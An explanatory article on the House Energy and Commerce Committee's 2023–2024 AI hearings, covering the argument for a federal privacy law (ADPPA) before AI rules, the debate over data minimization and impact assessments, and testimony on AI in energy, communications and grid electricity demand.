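# The House Energy and Commerce Committee's AI hearings under Chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers, 2023–2024

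## The committee, the hearings and the privacy bill behind them

The Committee on Energy and Commerce is a standing committee of the US House of Representatives. Between October 18 and December 13, 2023, it held five hearings on artificial intelligence, four in its subcommittees and one before the full committee. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican from Washington State, was its chair. Frank Pallone, a Democrat from New Jersey, was the ranking member, or senior member from the minority party. Both wanted Congress to pass a national data privacy law before writing rules for AI. They already had a bill to build on, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), which the committee had approved in July 2022 but the House never voted on.

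### What the committee can and cannot do

The House Energy and Commerce Committee has an unusually wide jurisdiction. Its *Activity Report of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) lists fifteen areas, including consumer protection, interstate and foreign commerce, public health, biomedical research, national energy policy and the regulation of communications. AI is not on the list. The committee's claim to the subject rests on the industries that use AI and the personal data that AI systems consume. Brett Guthrie, a later chair, made the claim in its broadest form when he said that "AI touches it all" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Energy and Commerce Committee Holds Hearing on AI and American Global Competitiveness*). Doris Matsui, the senior Democrat on the communications subcommittee, was more modest, telling her colleagues that AI reaches too far to fit neatly into any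 one committee (Matsui, 2023, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*).

A subcommittee is a standing panel of committee members that handles part of the committee's jurisdiction. It can hold hearings, amend bills and send them to the full committee, but its chair needs the full committee chair's approval to set a date. The committee had six subcommittees in this Congress, and Republicans held the majority on each, as they did on the full committee (29 to 23). At least three of the subcommittees that discussed AI were responsible for some part of privacy. The committee resolution that divided this work assigned consumer privacy and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to the subcommittee on innovation, data and commerce. It assigned communications privacy to the communications subcommittee and the privacy of health information technology to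 the health subcommittee.

The majority chooses most of the witnesses, since the chair calls the hearing and the chair's staff sends the invitations. House rules give the minority the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if most minority members ask. In practice, the two staffs usually agree on a panel in advance, with fewer seats for the minority. The published witness lists do not show which party invited each witness.

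The committee routinely announces a hearing a week ahead. Staff circulate a memo at least 48 hours before the hearing, and witnesses file written statements at least two working days before it. Each witness gives a short oral summary, then members of the two parties take turns asking questions for five minutes each. Members can send further questions in writing afterwards, and the answers go into the record.

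A hearing gathers testimony, but a bill needs several more steps to become law. The committee's activity report describes those steps for a bill on radio frequencies for commercial space launches. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, introduced it on January 31, 2023. The communications subcommittee held a hearing on it on February 8 and approved it on March 8, the full committee approved it on March 24, and the House passed it on July 25. The Senate still had to pass it before the president could sign it. The autumn AI hearings were at an earlier stage than the February 8 hearing because they examined topics rather than a bill.

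### The AI series

The table gives the five hearings of 2023 and a related one from 2024.

| Date | Panel | Title | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2023 | Innovation, Data, and Commerce | Safeguarding Data and Innovation: Setting (or Building) the Foundation for the Use of Artificial Intelligence | Victoria Espinel, BSA \| The Software Alliance; Amba Kak, AI Now Institute; Jon Leibowitz, former FTC chair; Raffi Krikorian, Emerson Collective; Clark Gregg, actor and screenwriter, SAG-AFTRA |
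| October 19, 2023 | Energy, Climate, and Grid Security | The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Powering America's Energy Future | Edward Abbo, C3 AI; Paul Dabbar, former Under Secretary for Science, Department of Energy; Jeremy Renshaw, Electric Power Research Institute |
| November 14, 2023 | Communications and Technology | Leveraging AI to Enhance American Communications | Nicol Turner Lee, Brookings Institution; Courtney Lang, Information Technology Industry Council; Sameh Yamany, VIAVI Solutions; Sam Rubin, Palo Alto Networks |
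| November 29, 2023 | Health | Understanding How AI is Changing Health Care | Christopher Longhurst, UC San Diego Health; David Newman-Toker, Johns Hopkins University; Benjamin Nguyen, Transcarent; Michael Schlosser, HCA Healthcare; Peter Shen, Siemens Healthineers |
| December 13, 2023 | Full committee | Leveraging Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation | Helena Fu, Department of Energy; Saif Khan, Department of Commerce; Micky Tripathi, Department of Health and Human Services |
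| June 4, 2024 | Energy, Climate, and Grid Security | Powering AI: Examining America's Energy and Technology Future | Tony Clark, Wilkinson Barker Knauer; Tom Hassenboehler, Electricity Customer Alliance; Philip Dion, Edison Electric Institute; Melissa Lott, Columbia University |

The first hearing appears under two titles. The minority's page, House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "Safeguarding Data and Innovation"* (2023), uses "Building the Foundation". The law firm Akin Gump's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continues Exploration of AI Across Sectors* (2023) uses "Setting the Foundation", as do the majority's papers.

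That first panel was the most mixed, with witnesses from a software industry association, a research institute critical of the industry and the actors' union, along with a former regulator and a technologist. Later panels drew more on the field each subcommittee covers. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Powering America's Energy Future"* (2023) lists the president of a business software company, a former Energy Department official and a researcher from the electricity industry's research body. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "Understanding How AI is Changing Health Care"* (2023) lists two doctors from university medical centers and three people from health care companies.

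The witnesses on November 14 included one think tank scholar (Turner Lee, 2023, *Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*), a representative of a technology trade association (Lang, 2023, *Written Testimony of Courtney Lang*), and representatives of two technology companies (Yamany, 2023, *VIAVI Testimony AI*; Rubin, 2023, *Palo Alto Networks Advises U.S. Government on AI and Cybersecurity*). Eight of the twenty witnesses in 2023 came from technology or health care businesses or from the technology industry's trade associations.

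Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Alphabet, the companies behind the best-known chatbots, had no witnesses of their own at any of the five hearings. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the majority staff's memo for the December 13 hearing, names all four as firms that had released chatbots that year. Members heard mostly from people who used AI, sold it to particular industries or studied its effects. They could not ask the largest developers directly what personal data had gone into their models, even though the series' main argument was about personal data.

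In June 2024, the same energy subcommittee that had examined what AI could do for the power system in October 2023 held a hearing on the power that AI would need. The panel listed in House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "Powering AI"* (2024) came largely from electricity policy and included the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities.

### A privacy campaign before an AI series

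McMorris Rodgers described the October 18 hearing as the committee's seventh of the year on data privacy, according to *Congress Growing Focus on AI Policy* (2023), published on the law blog Privacy World. It was the committee's first hearing of the year on AI.

The first hearing in the series was a subcommittee hearing on economic competition with China, where members of both parties called for the ADPPA. The second, on March 1, was about a national privacy standard, and the chair already cited AI in her case for one. In remarks published by the committee as *People Should Trust Their Data is Being Protected*, she said the country was at "an inflection point" and had to ensure that companies collected personal information responsibly if AI was to develop "with our values". She announced that the series would continue on March 23 with the chief executive of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video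 app.

The fifth hearing dealt with data brokers, companies that gather and sell information about people they often have no dealings with. McMorris Rodgers called these practices "surveilling in the dark" in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Data Brokers' Days of Surveilling in the Dark Should be Over*. At the sixth hearing, on April 27, she returned to the gaps between existing federal laws, which cover health, financial and children's data separately. In the committee's *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at E&C's Sixth Hearing on Data Privacy*, she also argued that large technology companies should have to assess how their algorithms amplify harmful content to children.

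By September 2023, AI was both an argument for privacy legislation and a competing demand on lawmakers' attention. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had just brought technology executives to Washington for a closed-door AI summit. A week later, McMorris Rodgers told a conference of privacy professionals in taped remarks that she feared lawmakers would lose sight of data protection. "It is paramount that we do this before jumping into any AI legislation," she said, as quoted in The Record's *Federal privacy legislation is the 'foundation for any AI efforts'*. Twelve states had passed general privacy laws by then, and she called the resulting patchwork of differing state laws unworkable.

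The committee's leaders had wanted a privacy law for years before the autumn AI hearings, and AI gave them a timely new reason for it. That doesn't make it a bad reason, but members' agreement on October 18 is weak evidence that privacy was the right place for AI policy to start, since most of them had settled on the bill before the question came up.

In *How privacy legislation can help address AI*, Kerry (2023), a Brookings Institution scholar who argued for the same approach that summer, conceded that he could be accused of treating privacy law as the tool for every technology problem. He answered that the ADPPA had already come a long way through Congress and that several of its provisions applied to AI, whether or not anyone called it an AI bill.

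### What the ADPPA would have done about AI

Pallone, McMorris Rodgers and the leaders of the data and commerce subcommittee introduced the bill, H.R. 8152, in June 2022, when Democrats held the House and Pallone was chair. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 on July 20, according to its official record, *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022). Twenty-nine Democrats and 24 Republicans voted yes, and three members did not vote. The two opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were both California Democrats. In the 2023 hearings, Leibowitz also told members the vote was 53 to 2, but Pallone said the next day that it was 50 to 2.

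**Data minimization** is a rule that a company may collect, use and keep only the personal data it needs for a permitted purpose, even if the user consents to more. Under a consent rule, by contrast, a company can get permission for almost any use with a long privacy notice and a click on "I agree". The ADPPA would have required the use to be "necessary and proportionate" to providing a product or service, or to another purpose on the bill's list. A company that held customers' messages to deliver them would have needed a permitted purpose before training a model on them.

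The rule would have had less effect on the chatbots that had made AI a political subject. Large models rely mostly on data copied from the internet, as the majority staff noted in their December memo. Much of that data is publicly available, and the ADPPA excluded publicly available information from its definition of covered data. The bill would have had the most effect on what companies learn about their own users and on the trade in such data.

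The bill would have barred most companies it covered from using personal data in ways that discriminate by race, gender, sexual orientation or other protected characteristics, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152*. Civil rights law already forbids much discrimination in housing and hiring. Kerry thought the provision was groundbreaking because it would have strengthened those protections when software using personal data makes all or part of the decision.

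**Algorithm impact assessments.** An impact assessment is a documented evaluation of the harms an AI system may cause, such as discrimination, made by its developer, its user or an outside auditor. The ADPPA had two versions of the duty. The heavier one fell on "large data holders", which Kerry describes as entities with at least $250 million in annual revenue and data from at least five million people or devices. If such a company used an algorithm that posed a consequential risk of harm, it had to file an assessment with the FTC within two years of enactment and every year after that. The National Law Review lists some of the contents:

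- the algorithm's purpose and the data it used;
- whether the algorithm was necessary and proportionate;
- the steps taken to reduce possible harm.

Other companies had a lighter duty, a "design evaluation" of an algorithm's structure and inputs.

Kerry supported these provisions but criticized several parts of them. He found the word "consequential" unclear. The definition of a covered algorithm included anything that "facilitates" a human decision, which could cover tools that leave the decision to the person. He thought the design evaluation was too narrow, because it applied only to an algorithm's developer. A mid-sized property manager that bought tenant-screening software, for example, would not have had to evaluate it. Kerry also wanted companies to measure their systems' actual results before and after deployment and to tell the public about those systems, whereas the bill made publishing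 even a summary optional.

The bill also excluded data that an employer processes about employees acting in their professional capacity. Software that a company uses to rank or monitor its own staff could therefore have fallen outside the bill. The HR Policy Association, which represents employers, welcomed the exclusion.

The bill would have given people the right to see the data a company held about them, correct it and have it deleted. It would also have created a public registry of data brokers, with a "Do Not Collect" mechanism that let a person send one request to every registered broker. Deletion is harder to apply to AI than to ordinary records, because erasing a row from a database does not change a model already trained on it.

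The FTC, state attorneys general and individuals could all have enforced the law, according to *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Advances in Congress* (2022) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Individuals would have had a private right of action, meaning they could sue a company that broke the law. At the July 2022 session, committee members changed the bill so that private suits could begin two years after the law took effect instead of four, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *House Committee Passes Comprehensive Federal Privacy Legislation* (2022). They also explicitly gave California's privacy agency the power to enforce the federal law. McMorris Rodgers voted for the package, but by March 2023 she was warning that parts of the old bill could invite abuse by plaintiffs' lawyers.

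Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, underlay the enforcement question. A federal "floor" sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a "ceiling" prevents them from going further. The ADPPA would have displaced many state privacy rules, with exceptions that included state protections for employees. This was a much larger concession for California, which had a strong privacy law, than for a state with none. The House ended its term without voting on the bill. POPVOX's *Committee on Energy and Commerce* records a subcommittee hearing as late as June 3, 2026, on legislation to create a federal privacy law.

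## The case for a privacy law before AI rules

All five witnesses at the October 18 hearing asked Congress for a national privacy law, and so did senior members of both parties. Their argument is that AI systems run on data, much of it about people, so a rule on collecting and using data governs AI at its source. Software that screens tenants or recognizes faces, for example, learns from personal records and takes in more as people use it. A company can't train on, leak or sell a record it never collected. Congress can write such a rule without settling what counts as AI or guessing which products will exist in five years. The rule also has to come early, because deleting a record after a model has trained on it does not undo the training.

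McMorris Rodgers said that "data is the lifeblood of artificial intelligence." She called a national standard a "first step towards a safe and prosperous AI future", as Privacy World reported, and wanted members to think first about how companies collect data, what they plan to do with it and whether they keep it secure. Gus Bilirakis of Florida, the subcommittee's Republican chair, said that without a standard "bad actors may have unfettered access" to people's most sensitive information, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

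Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, gave the clearest example of the security argument in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*. The Taliban had obtained biometric data on Afghan citizens from American-managed databases in Afghanistan. Kak expected AI to make companies hoard more data of this kind.

Republicans also argued that a privacy law would help American companies compete. Larry Bucshon of Indiana said a national framework would help innovators "keep their edge against competitors abroad", the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) reported. In March remarks published by the committee, McMorris Rodgers had linked the year's first privacy hearing to America's "global competitive edge against China". It isn't obvious how limiting what companies may do with data would help them compete. Victoria Espinel, head of the software trade group BSA, gave one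 answer in *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (2023). She said that consumers and businesses have to trust the technology before the country sees its benefits, and that the United States would have a stronger voice in global AI rules if it had some of its own.

Pallone wanted limits on the companies themselves. "The bedrock of any AI regulation must be privacy legislation," he said in remarks published by House Energy and Commerce Democrats as *Pallone Stresses Need for Comprehensive, Federal Privacy Legislation* (2023). He said the legislation had to include data minimization and algorithmic accountability, meaning duties to test automated systems and answer for what they do. He called the existing reliance on notice and consent "wholly insufficient". He also said AI was already causing harm, with scammers cloning voices to trick people into sending money, chatbots leaking medical records,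 and AI systems discriminating against women applying for jobs and people of color looking for housing.

Data minimization would help with only some of that list. It leaves a company with less data to leak, but does little to stop a scammer from copying a voice from a public video. A separate part of the ADPPA addressed discrimination by banning discriminatory uses of data. The privacy bill that members wanted to pass first already contained AI rules, so the choice between privacy first and AI first was less stark than it sounded. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted to go further and told colleagues to return to the privacy bill and add AI to it.

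Advocates outside Congress encouraged them. The day before the hearing, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the committee's leaders in *Consumer Privacy Should Be Featured at the Hearing* (2023) that federal privacy legislation was "a foundational pillar of AI governance".

Pallone doubted that the House could pass anything. It had been without a Speaker for 16 days, a government shutdown was possible in another 30, and he blamed Republicans for both. The hearing paused so that members could vote for a Speaker.

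### Is a privacy law enough?

Kak came closest to arguing that a privacy law should come before AI rules. "Data privacy regulation is AI regulation," she wrote. Regulators already had privacy, consumer protection and competition laws, and she wanted Congress to strengthen those before writing new ones. She thought starting over would benefit the largest companies by causing delay and giving them more influence over the new rules. She was open to AI-specific rules later, once lawmakers could see what the existing laws didn't cover.

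She offered several cases as evidence:

- **Italy.** In March 2023 the Italian privacy regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT over the way OpenAI had collected and stored personal data. It lifted the ban in April, after the company disclosed more and let users keep their conversations out of training.
- **Illinois.** The state requires companies to get consent before they collect face scans and other biometric data. The American Civil Liberties Union used that law against Clearview AI, which claimed to have taken more than 10 billion faceprints from online photos. Under their settlement, Clearview can't offer its database to most private businesses.
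- **Amazon.** The FTC penalized the company for keeping children's data from its Alexa voice assistant indefinitely and using it to improve the Alexa algorithm.

These cases show that privacy law can reach AI companies, and in Italy it did so within weeks. They are weaker evidence for data minimization, the rule Kak most wanted. OpenAI got back into Italy largely by adding disclosures and opt-outs. The Illinois law depends on consent, which Kak thought a poor safeguard for individuals dealing with very large companies. She also noted that the Clearview settlement did not limit police use outside Illinois. The Amazon case is the closest fit, since the company kept data too long and reused it, but the case rested on a children's privacy law, and adults have no federal equivalent.

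Kak's strongest argument for minimization was about work. Employees can hardly refuse monitoring software that their employer installs, so their consent means very little, but a minimization rule would still apply. The ADPPA, the bill she recommended, excluded employee data, so it might not have helped them. She also valued the right to see one's own data, which workers had used to challenge automated hiring and firing before an Amsterdam appeals court. But such rights only help if people use them. Kak cited figures that Walmart had reported under California's privacy law, which showed 55,351 requests to stop the sale of personal information but only 2,542 to delete it. Those numbers are small for a retailer of Walmart's size, which is a good reason to want a rule that works without anyone filing a request.

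Jon Leibowitz, the former FTC chair, agreed that privacy should come first but thought existing law was "not an adequate match" for the misuse of AI. *Why Enacting a Bipartisan Federal Privacy Law Would Lay the Foundation* (Leibowitz, 2023) describes the gaps in that law. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, so it could probably stop the company that had used an AI-generated Tom Hanks to advertise a dental plan, but a deceptive deepfake that sells nothing might fall outside its authority. Copyright and product liability cases move slowly through the courts and would solve only part of the problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a good framework for managing AI risks, but the agency can only issue guidance.

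He therefore wanted an AI statute too, but he doubted that anyone yet knew the best approach and thought a comprehensive law "may be several years away". He argued that Congress could work on both at once, but that the privacy bill was already written and three of the White House's five principles for AI were core parts of it. This argument doesn't require believing, as Kak did, that privacy law covers most of what AI rules need to address. It does depend on a privacy bill passing quickly, and the committee was still holding hearings on one in June 2026. Leibowitz disclosed that he had invested in a privacy technology company and an AI compliance company, both of which could gain from new rules.

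Espinel wanted AI legislation alongside a privacy law and saw no need to pass one before the other. "I urge you not to wait," she wrote of AI legislation. Her AI law would cover high-risk uses, which she defined as systems that determine whether someone can get housing, a job, credit, education, health care, insurance or access to public places. Some of her proposed changes to the ADPPA would have protected BSA's members, which include Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce and mostly sell software to other businesses. She wanted to exempt service providers from the ban on discriminatory data use, because a provider may have no way of knowing what data a customer used for which decision. That's a fair point about blame, but the exemption would leave the customer responsible for software it may not understand.

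The actor Clark Gregg described a problem that a privacy law could solve only in part. Gregg (2023) argued that a performer's voice, face and even gait are biometric data and deserve protection as such. The Hill reported that he told members someone had sent him a lifelike fake pornographic video of himself, which he called "terrifying". But studios release an actor's performances for anyone to watch, and AI developers can copy them from the internet. A law limiting what companies learn about their customers doesn't settle whether a developer may imitate a voice from a film. Gregg also asked for intellectual property protection and complained that AI copies made it harder for performers to compete for work, which is a labor question as much as a privacy one.

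### Does data minimization hold AI back?

*Testimony of Raffi Krikorian* (2023) says that data minimization "may be in direct conflict" with AI systems' need for more data. Krikorian was chief technology officer of the Emerson Collective, which combines philanthropy with venture investing, and had earlier run engineering at Twitter and self-driving cars at Uber. He described a button that Twitter offered to other websites while he worked there. Readers saw a way to share a link, but the button also notified Twitter each time someone visited a page that carried it. The company could use that browsing history to feed its algorithms and sell advertisers access to people's interests.

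A minimization rule would handle that case fairly easily. Twitter needed to know which link someone had shared, but it would have had to justify tracking everyone else who opened the page. Krikorian also raised a harder case, in which computers find patterns that no person would think to look for in large amounts of data. The retailer Target, for example, had used purchase histories and demographic data to work out which couples were expecting a child. He thought it nearly impossible to trace how a particular piece of data had helped an algorithm reach a decision. If so, neither a company nor a regulator could easily show whether the company needed a given record. The rule's effect would then depend heavily on how the FTC and the courts read the ADPPA's "necessary and proportionate" test.

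Krikorian supported the bill anyway, but he thought minimization alone wouldn't protect people enough. Companies like Clearview can collect photos that people post publicly, and a smart speaker records guests who never agreed to its terms. He wanted companies to explain their use of data better, let people follow their data from collection to deletion, and offer apps that work without personalization, even at a higher price. His call for better explanations is somewhat at odds with his own view that notice and consent "are failing us".

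Kak treated the conflict as a competition issue. She argued that free data on the public web was likely to dwindle or lose value, partly because sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow had begun to restrict access. That would favor companies with large stores of customer data, such as Google with Gmail, Drive and YouTube, and their advantage would grow unless the law limited the reuse of such data for training.

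A later report by a House task force on AI gave some support to both witnesses. The task force accepted that models do better with larger and more diverse data, according to Lawfare, and it cited allegations that Google had used data from Gmail and Google Docs to train its AI tools. So minimization would probably make models worse, because the data Kak wanted to put off limits can also improve them. Neither she nor Krikorian estimated how much worse. A new rule could also hurt competition by binding newcomers more tightly than companies that had already trained their models on years of customer data, a risk Kak did not address.

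The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, raised a different objection in a letter to the committee's leaders that November. It warned that limits on the data companies may collect could make it harder to keep the results of AI systems "lawful and non-discriminatory" (Quaadman, 2023).

For example, suppose an employer's software screens 1,000 job applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. It passes 180 people from group A (30 percent) and 60 from group B (15 percent). An employer that knows each applicant's group can see the gap and look for the cause. If a privacy rule forbids the employer to hold that information, it can see only that 240 of 1,000 people passed. The software may still be favoring group A, perhaps through home addresses or schools that differ between the groups, but the employer has no way to measure the gap.

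For support, Quaadman quoted *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off*, a Stanford policy brief in which Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023) wrote that minimization "can come to clash with algorithmic fairness". Their evidence comes from the US government, which has had to follow a minimization rule since the Privacy Act of 1974. When President Biden ordered federal agencies to check their programs for unequal treatment, 25 agencies filed plans and 21 of them named missing demographic data as a substantial barrier. As late as 2022, the Department of Agriculture was recording people's race by "visual observation" when it had no other information.

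The problem is real, but the evidence only partly applies to companies. Several of the barriers that Gupta and colleagues found had little to do with minimization. Agencies usually need White House approval before they can add questions to a form, a credit law forbids collecting race data for many small business loans, and some agencies had outdated computer systems or feared bad publicity. Gupta and colleagues also did not want to abandon minimization. Quaadman quoted the problem they described but not their remedy, which was for agencies to collect demographic data securely, use it only to check for unequal treatment, and keep it away from the staff who run the program. For example, the Treasury's tax analysts could have census data, but the tax auditors could not. They also argued that an agency needs demographic data to serve people equitably, so holding it is consistent with minimization.

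Congress could have put the same remedy into the ADPPA by adding testing for disparate impact to the bill's 17 permitted purposes. Disparate impact is harm that a neutral-looking practice does to one group more than another. Espinel, who supported the bill's aims, pointed out that the list did not specifically include such testing. A company could still have argued that it needed group data to comply with the bill's ban on discrimination, but cautious lawyers would have preferred an explicit exception. The Chamber's objection is therefore a good argument for adding that exception, but it does little to justify rejecting minimization.

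An exception would carry its own risks. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) acknowledged in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that most technical methods for making algorithms fair need demographic data, but they warned that collecting it can harm the people and communities it describes. They also rejected the idea that enough data and clever enough methods can overcome discrimination. A file of applicants' race or sexuality is the kind of record that minimization is supposed to prevent, so limits on who may see it and for what purpose matter as much as permission to collect it.

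### Who should check the systems?

Espinel and Kak both wanted impact assessments, and Schakowsky asked how the law should certify them. Espinel said companies should do their own. According to IAPP, she told the subcommittee that auditors had "no accredited body" and no commonly agreed standard to apply. Kak replied that companies would be "grading their own homework".

Their written and spoken testimony together give two quite different systems:

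| | Espinel | Kak |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The companies that develop or use the system | Independent researchers, civil society groups or a federal agency |
| When | Every year, for high-risk uses | Before release, and again while the system is in use |
| Who sees the result | The FTC, during an investigation; the public gets a certificate of compliance | Regulators and the public |
| If the assessment finds harm | The company takes steps to fix it | Penalties, and an end to systems whose design makes the harm inevitable |

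Espinel compared an assessment to a report card that shows a company where its problems are so that it can deal with them. She suggested that companies build their programs on the federal AI risk framework, and BSA had published its own framework in 2021. Kak worried that the industry would end up setting the standards it was assessed against. She wanted the public to set the terms, and she wanted assessors to look beyond narrow technical measures and laboratory conditions. She also had doubts about audits, writing that any standard could turn into a "superficial checkbox exercise" that did more to protect companies from liability than to protect the public.

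Espinel was right that outside audits need an agreed standard. Without one, an auditor can pass almost anything, and the certificate may then do what Kak feared. But a shortage of accredited auditors is a reason to start accrediting them, and Espinel herself spoke of pieces that were missing "right now". Congress could have required company assessments immediately and outside audits later, once a federal agency had approved the standards. The ADPPA was closer to Espinel's model, since it left the assessments to the companies and made publication optional.

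The argument had changed little by May 2025, when Kak testified again at an AI hearing before the same subcommittee, by then renamed Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade. Democrats were still calling for privacy protections, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* (2025). Trahan (2025), a Massachusetts Democrat, said in *Statement of Subcommittee Member Lori Trahan* that Republicans had "killed comprehensive privacy legislation to minimize data collection". She also accused them of rejecting a transparency bill that would have let independent auditors check whether large technology companies were obeying the law. Congress had passed neither measure.

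## What the energy, communications, health and agency hearings added

In the four later hearings of 2023, members turned to the use of AI in power plants, phone networks, hospitals and federal agencies. They kept asking for a privacy law, but many of the risks they heard about, such as a sabotaged chip or a bad map, had little to do with personal data.

### Energy, October 19

Jeff Duncan, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the energy subcommittee, told the panel, "We really don't know a lot about this subject," according to Latitude Media, an energy news site. Most of what the witnesses described was already in use.

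Edward Abbo's company, C3 AI, sells software that predicts equipment failures. It compares sensor readings with maintenance records, weather and drone pictures, then flags machines that look likely to fail so operators can repair them first. Abbo (2023) wrote in *Statement of Ed Abbo* that one customer had used it on more than 10,000 pieces of equipment and raised availability and production by 5 percent. The figure comes from the seller, who did not name the customer, and the software was only part of a wider maintenance program.

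Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute told members that automated operation of the grid might be more than a decade away, but that models could already recommend actions to its operators, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. The institute, a nonprofit, had worked on more than 70 AI projects. In an article after the hearing, Renshaw gave the example of wind turbine gearboxes, where early warning lets a company do cheap maintenance instead of an expensive repair. Other tools forecast demand or scan camera feeds for wildfire smoke.

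Dabbar (2023), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Powering America's Energy Future*, described drones that fly down a street after a storm, identify the damage pole by pole and order replacement parts. He also wanted companies to use generative AI to draft permit applications modeled on earlier approved filings, and regulators to use it to review the applications. That could save months, but an application modeled on an earlier one may miss what is different about the new site.

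Frank Pallone called AI models "black boxes" whose decisions nobody could fully explain, and said people had to remain the key decision-makers on the grid, with time to intervene. Abbo similarly wanted human operators to act on the software's recommendations, and he wanted strict limits on anything semi-autonomous. These safeguards work only if operators have the time and the grounds to disagree with the software, and they have few grounds when its recommendations can't be explained.

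The witnesses disagreed most clearly about security. Renshaw said AI would help both attackers and defenders. Dabbar warned that China could build physical back doors into chips and leave holes in algorithms to allow sabotage, and he asked Congress to ban all Chinese chips, software, electric vehicle components and power grid controls immediately. Sreedhar Sistu, a vice president at the equipment maker Schneider Electric, preferred cybersecurity standards written jointly by industry and government. (The minority's list for the hearing omits Sistu, who was a fourth witness.) Standards would apply to every supplier, including American ones with careless security. But because a buyer can't easily inspect a chip for a hidden back door, Dabbar had the better argument for the most sensitive grid controls. He didn't estimate what his much broader ban would cost.

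### Electricity for AI

Sistu also told members that Schneider estimated AI's power demand at 4.3 gigawatts worldwide, excluding China, and expected it to reach 13.5 to 20 gigawatts by 2028. The United States accounted for an estimated 30 to 45 percent of the demand. Dabbar said that Loudoun County, Virginia, would need about 3 gigawatts of new power every year just for new data centers, the equivalent of three large nuclear plants. Data centers do much more than run AI, but the two estimates are still hard to reconcile, since one county would be adding about 70 percent of Schneider's global AI total each year.

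The subcommittee returned to the question on June 4, 2024. Duncan cited estimates that national electricity demand would grow by 5 percent a year through the end of the decade, and by as much as 20 percent in some areas. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, expected 40 gigawatts of new demand and 40 gigawatts of plant closures. Tony Clark, a former federal energy regulator, compared the closures to losing all of New York State's summer generating capacity, according to Tech Policy Press. Some utilities had requests for power from data centers that equaled or exceeded the size of their entire systems. Clark doubted that developers would build all of these data centers, but said even a quarter would be a lot.

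Members of both parties accepted that electricity demand was rising but disagreed about how to meet it. Duncan blamed the early closure of coal, gas and nuclear plants, and said data centers that run around the clock can't depend on wind and solar power. Diana DeGette of Colorado, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, blamed long delays in connecting new plants and batteries to the grid. McMorris Rodgers described the issue as a contest with China. "If we fail, China will control our future," she said, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Look To Boost Electricity Grid Ahead of AI Surge* (2024).

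Melissa Lott, a Columbia University energy researcher, supported parts of both arguments. She said the cheapest reliable system combined plants that can run at any time with renewables and storage. Building plants without also improving the grid and reducing peak demand, she said, would make electricity more expensive or less reliable. Tom Hassenboehler, who spoke for a coalition of commercial, industrial and residential electricity customers, said AI accounted for a minority of the growth in demand, with factories, electric vehicles and heating also contributing.

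So far, Duncan's 5 percent looks too high for the country as a whole. Electricity demand has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year over the past five years, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI and the Grid* (2026), a staff memo for an April 2026 hearing. Walton's *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (2026) reports a federal forecast of 2 percent growth in 2026 and 2027. Over six years, 5 percent annual growth would raise demand by about a third, and 2 percent by about an eighth.

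Forecasts of data centers' electricity use, by contrast, have risen. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centers could use 11.8 percent of US electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. They count the equipment that companies plan to buy and model how much power each device and its cooling will use. The April 2026 committee memo still used a 2024 estimate of up to 9.1 percent, below the bottom of their range.

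*Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reported that the research firm BloombergNEF expected data center demand of 194 gigawatts in 2035, 83 percent more than it had forecast seven months earlier. National electricity demand can still grow slowly for now, because data centers started from a small share of it. But a forecast that changes so much in seven months is a poor basis for deciding how many power plants to build.

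If the data centers never arrive, other customers may pay for plants and lines that nobody needs. Duncan said in 2024 that the companies causing the costs should pay them. One of the bills before the subcommittee in April 2026 would require state regulators to consider making customers that draw 100 megawatts or more pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, but regulators could still reject the idea.

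### Communications, November 14

Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, urged lawmakers to treat AI as an extension of the automation that phone and internet companies had used for years. Software can predict a network fault, reroute traffic around it and test a repair on a digital copy of the network. Lang wrote that in early demonstrations, AI had helped networks carry roughly 10 percent more data over the same radio frequencies, depending on conditions.

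Phone carriers use automated analysis to block suspected robocalls, while scammers can use AI to imitate a human voice in thousands of calls at once. Three weeks before the hearing, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had announced plans for an inquiry into the problem. Lang said the existing robocall law already let a regulator deal with an AI risk, and wanted Congress to look for such laws before writing new ones.

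Lang and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution disagreed about using AI for broadband maps. The maps help determine where the $42.5 billion federal broadband program spends its money, and they rely on coverage data from internet providers, which residents can challenge. Lang said a machine learning model could use past data to identify buildings whose listed coverage was probably accurate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Subcommittee Witnesses Disagree on AI for Broadband Maps* (2023). Turner Lee replied that rural data could be too sparse and poor for this, and urged restraint in using AI for "critical government functions".

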